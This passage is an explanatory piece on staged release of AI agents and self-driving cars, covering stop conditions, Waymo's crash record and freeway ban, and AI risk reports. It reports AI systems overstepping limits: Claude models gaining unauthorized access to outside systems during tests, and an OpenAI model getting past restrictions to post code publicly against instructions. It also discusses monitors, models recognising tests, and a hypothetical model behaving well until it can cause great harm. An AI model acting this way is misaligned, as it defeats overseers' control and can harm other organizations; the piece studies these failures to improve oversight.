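Krentsel and colleagues recommend testing and releasing software that AI agents write in four stages. The developer first runs the software on recorded or simulated requests. In the second stage, shadow deployment, the software receives a copy of the real requests but its decisions have no effect. The developer then releases it to a small "canary" group, and after that gradually to everyone else. Before the canary stage, the developer should cause some failures on purpose to check that staff can contain the damage and restore the previous version.

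The table shows how the shop could release its refund agent after the shadow stage. It assumes that auditors catch every wrong approval and that each one costs $40.

| Stage | Requests a month | Wrong approvals in an ordinary month | Stop at | Monthly loss if the faulty wording reaches 5% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1,000 | 1 | 5 | $2,000 |
| One region | 10,000 | 10 | 20 | $20,000 |
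| Everywhere | 100,000 | 100 | 130 | $200,000 |

The shop has to choose the stopping points in advance, because a manager who has already announced the wider release will be tempted to explain away seven wrong approvals in the first month. With these limits, the chance of stopping in an ordinary month is below 0.4% at every stage. If the wording spread during a month, the shop would certainly stop.

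The limits also depend on exposure, the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred. Five wrong approvals are alarming among 1,000 requests, but a region with 10,000 requests would have at least five in 97% of ordinary months. For a car, exposure is usually the number of miles driven.

A stage without serious failures is only limited evidence that a larger stage will be safe. At the highest failure rate consistent with the rule of three, a next stage ten times as large would produce 30 serious failures on average, and one twice as large would produce six. The developer should widen access more slowly when the possible failures are more serious.

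Limits on permissions can reduce the damage further. Krentsel and colleagues suggest that an agent that has handled thousands of refunds below $100 should pass its first four-figure refund to a person. If nobody is available to decide, the agent should take only actions that people can reverse.

A small stage can also hide how people will adapt. If the shop sends a random 1% of requests to the agent, a customer who tries the faulty wording will reach the agent only about once in 100 attempts and will have little reason to recommend it on a forum. Giving the agent every request from one region is a better test because customers there can learn that the wording works, although it also costs the shop more if they do.

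### What to do after a surprise

Krentsel and colleagues recommend an outer loop around ordinary testing, in which the people responsible use evidence from real use to revise the tests and the assumptions behind them:

1. Save the evidence needed to reproduce what happened.
2. Find out whether the fault lies in the system, the written requirements, the environment model, the tests or a safeguard.
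3. Correct whatever was at fault.
4. Build and test the system again.
5. Release it gradually, with limited exposure, fixed stop conditions and a recovery plan that staff have tried out.

The diagnosis matters because different faults need different repairs. The refund agent's bad month had two causes. The agent approved requests that it was required to refuse, so the developer should correct the agent and add the wording to the tests. The shop had also assumed that customers would keep writing as they did before, which was a model gap. Correcting only the agent's response to that wording would leave the shop just as unprepared for the next new wording, so the shop also needs a monitor that reports when any phrase suddenly becomes more common. If the agent had instead refused honest customers because the requirements covered only wrong payments, the shop would have had to change the requirements.

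After a surprise, investigators should also search for similar cases that nobody noticed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Krentsel and colleagues find a model gap, because the testers wrongly assumed that the models were isolated, and a requirement gap, because nothing required the models to stop when the environment contradicted their instructions.

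Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a group of tests that also had internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

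Finding the four known incidents again is a useful check on the scan. A scan that missed half of all such incidents would find all four only about 6% of the time, so this one probably catches more than half. Four cases are too few to show that it catches nearly all, and it might still miss an incident that looked very different from them.

### How many miles are enough

Self-driving cars show how much exposure a developer may need. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are no more deadly than human drivers. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. If the cars drive n miles without a death, the distance needed for 95% confidence that their rate is no higher is

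n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

This is the rule of three applied to miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

The test is also hard to pass. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance. Cars with half the human death rate would still have at least one death about 78% of the time and so fail the test. If one death occurs, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles.

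Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much easier to study because they are about 70 times as common.

These calculations assume that the cars stay the same. But developers change the software long before it has driven 275 million miles, and the outer loop requires them to change it after every serious surprise. Miles driven by an older version are only indirect evidence about the new one.

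### Waymo's record

Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service in several US cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had been in about 180 crashes that injured someone. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have been in about 1,020 such crashes over the same distance in the same areas, so the cars had 82% fewer. They had 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, about 3 instead of an estimated 58.

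The comparison is careful, although Waymo made it itself. Waymo uses police records from the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human crash figure to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that police never hear about. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo could not adjust for the time of day, which also affects crash risk.

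*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, estimates that in about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in 64 crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police.

The reduction in injury crashes depends heavily on the local human drivers. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles. Human drivers had 6.71 and 2.49, so the reductions were 90% and 65%. To forecast the effect in a new city, Waymo would need to know how people drive there as well as how its own cars drive.

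The forecast also has to allow for trips that would not have happened without the service. Replacing a human-driven mile with a Waymo mile avoids 82% of the injury crashes expected on that mile, but an additional Waymo mile adds 18% of the crashes expected on a human-driven mile. The service would therefore increase injury crashes only if more than 82% of its miles were additional, assuming it did not affect how other people drove.

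The record provides much less evidence about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over this distance. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistical comparison. The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but a rare kind of crash that usually kills could have little effect on the injury figures.

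### Cars in a construction closure

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the California Department of Motor Vehicles responded by banning Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard". Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway driving in its other markets but kept operating on California's city streets.

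The ban does not contradict Waymo's safety figures, which compare crash rates only on city streets. The company says it has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. Freeway driving was also a recent stage of the release, and Waymo had allowed it in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

The figures also count only crashes. A car that drives past construction workers without hitting anyone doesn't change the injury rate, however dangerously it drove. Even if each of the three cars had injured someone and Waymo had added those crashes to its total, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82.1% to 81.8%. An average over hundreds of millions of miles can therefore be accurate and still fail to show a serious danger to a small group, such as people who repair freeways at night.

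Shared software makes this danger greater. Human drivers make different mistakes, so a confusing set of cones will mislead only some of them. Waymo's cars are much more alike, and three of them made the same mistake at the same closure. A fault that rarely matters can affect many cars at once when the conditions that trigger it occur.

By November, this kind of event was no longer surprising. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that Waymo cars had driven into construction zones on May 18, and that restrictions and corrective actions had followed. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* notes that this was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had halted freeway rides in California. The first round of the outer loop had therefore failed, because either the repair did not work or it did not cover every kind of closure.

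The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, and showing this through ordinary driving alone could take a long time. If such incidents happen about once every six months of freeway service, there would be a 37% chance of six months without an incident even after a useless repair. It would take about 18 months without one to reach 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all. Waymo could get evidence faster by building closures on a test track. If its cars stayed out of 300 different test closures, the rule of three would put the chance of entering a similar closure below about 1%. That would be convincing only if the test closures varied as much as real ones.

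The regulator could limit its response because Waymo's service was divided by place and type of road. It withdrew permission for freeways but not for city streets, where the service had been measured much better.

### OpenAI's long-running model

A developer can also use its own staff as the first stage. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that can work on one problem for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got past it. OpenAI's tests before release had not revealed these failures.

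OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It also trained the model to follow its instructions better over long runs and added a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user. Many earlier safeguards judged each action separately, but a series of acceptable actions can lead to a result that nobody would approve. The new monitor therefore reviews the whole trajectory.

To check these changes, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed as low severity. It then restored limited access and, after several weeks, reported seeing no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

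The replays are good evidence that the monitor can recognize failures like the ones that inspired it. They are weaker evidence about new kinds of failure, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behavior in the replays. The weeks without a serious incident are more relevant to future use, but OpenAI does not say how many runs they included, so an outsider cannot calculate a bound on the failure rate.

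Outsiders can trace the effects of one of the incidents. The model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a better way to adjust the training as it went along. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service. But the contest's instructions were to submit code on the public site GitHub, and the model did so despite restrictions meant to block outside access.

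OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record entries cite it as a source, and they lowered the record from 3,030 steps to 2,890. One of these came from another AI system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. Opus found the submission and used its ideas.

A count of the model's unwanted outputs would include this submission once, but its effect continued through the work of people and at least one other AI after OpenAI had acted. The size of that effect is uncertain because someone else might have found the same technique, and it is unclear from the citations how many of the 140 steps the technique saved. The effect was harmless and perhaps useful, but closing the submission would have come just as late if the model had published private data.

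### Judging a forecast of catastrophe

Some forecasts concern effects that nobody would be willing to observe even once. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe because they are misaligned, meaning that they act against their developers' intentions. It argues that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment affecting all their behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the possible harm. The report rates the overall risk as low, but lists ways this assessment could be wrong, for example if the models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

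Waiting to see what happens is a poor way to check a forecast of a rare catastrophe. A year without a catastrophe has a probability of 99% if the annual risk is 1%, and 99.9% if the risk is 0.1%. Such a year would therefore barely help a reviewer decide which estimate was better, so the reviewer has to judge the argument behind each one.

METR attempted this in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low as of July, but they based this mainly on the limits of the models' abilities and had less confidence in the safeguards and the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from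 the public version also suggested to them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

How long a low rating remains valid depends on the reason for it. If the risk is low because the safeguards work, it may stay low when the next model arrives, but if it is low because the models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, every improvement in their abilities weakens the forecast. The rating has already changed once, as *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic rated the same risk "very low" in its previous report.

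The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues state that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review.

METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risks from AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but describes it as plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold for this risk. Such a threshold can serve as a stop condition only if people can agree on whether a model has reached it, which is much harder for research ability than for a count of wrong refunds.

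### When release is a poor way to learn

The main argument for learning from release is that other methods cannot replace it. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot establish safety before cars go on sale, and they recommend regulations that can change with the technology. Waiting can also do harm. Waymo estimates that its cars have already been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. It also cites a RAND model in which releasing cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for much safer ones.

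Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's version of this choice an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed to serious harm. Staged release works well when each stage produces evidence quickly and limits the damage in the meantime. These conditions hold fairly well for refunds and city driving but fail for several kinds of harm.

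Irreversible harm is the most obvious problem for a staged release, but it does not rule one out by itself. Nobody can undo a fatal crash, but a small fleet of self-driving cars can cause only a limited number before someone stops it, and human drivers cause fatal crashes too. Harm that can keep growing after the release stops is a greater problem. If a model publishes instructions for a dangerous weapon, people can copy them without using the model again, so one output may be enough to cause this kind of harm. Limiting the model to a thousand users would make such an output less likely but would not limit its consequences.

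When a harm is slow to appear, a staged release can reach many people before anyone detects it. Suppose a chatbot makes some users dependent on it, but the problem takes a year to become visible. If the developer starts with 1,000 users and doubles the number every month, it will have about four million by the time the first cases appear, and no earlier stage will have shown a problem. To avoid this, the developer would have to hold each stage for at least as long as the harm takes to appear, which few companies will do when they replace their models every few months.

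Harm spread thinly across many users may never produce an incident to investigate. If a chatbot raised the share of its users who hold some opinion from 50% to 51%, no single conversation would look unusual. A developer could detect the change by choosing at random who gets access first and comparing them with the people still waiting. A standard calculation shows that an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 39,000 people in each group. The early stages of a large release are therefore valuable for research, but only if the developer measures opinions before everyone has access.

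Very rare harm is likely to appear only after the release has become large. That may be acceptable for crashes if the system prevents many more than it causes. But even one catastrophe is too many, so the developer needs warning signs that are more common than the harm itself. California's regulator used such a sign when it banned Waymo from freeways because its cars had entered closures, before anyone was hurt. Cars will probably enter many closures for each worker they hit. Counting near misses is useful only for harms that usually have them, and a model that behaved well until it had the opportunity to do great damage would provide none.
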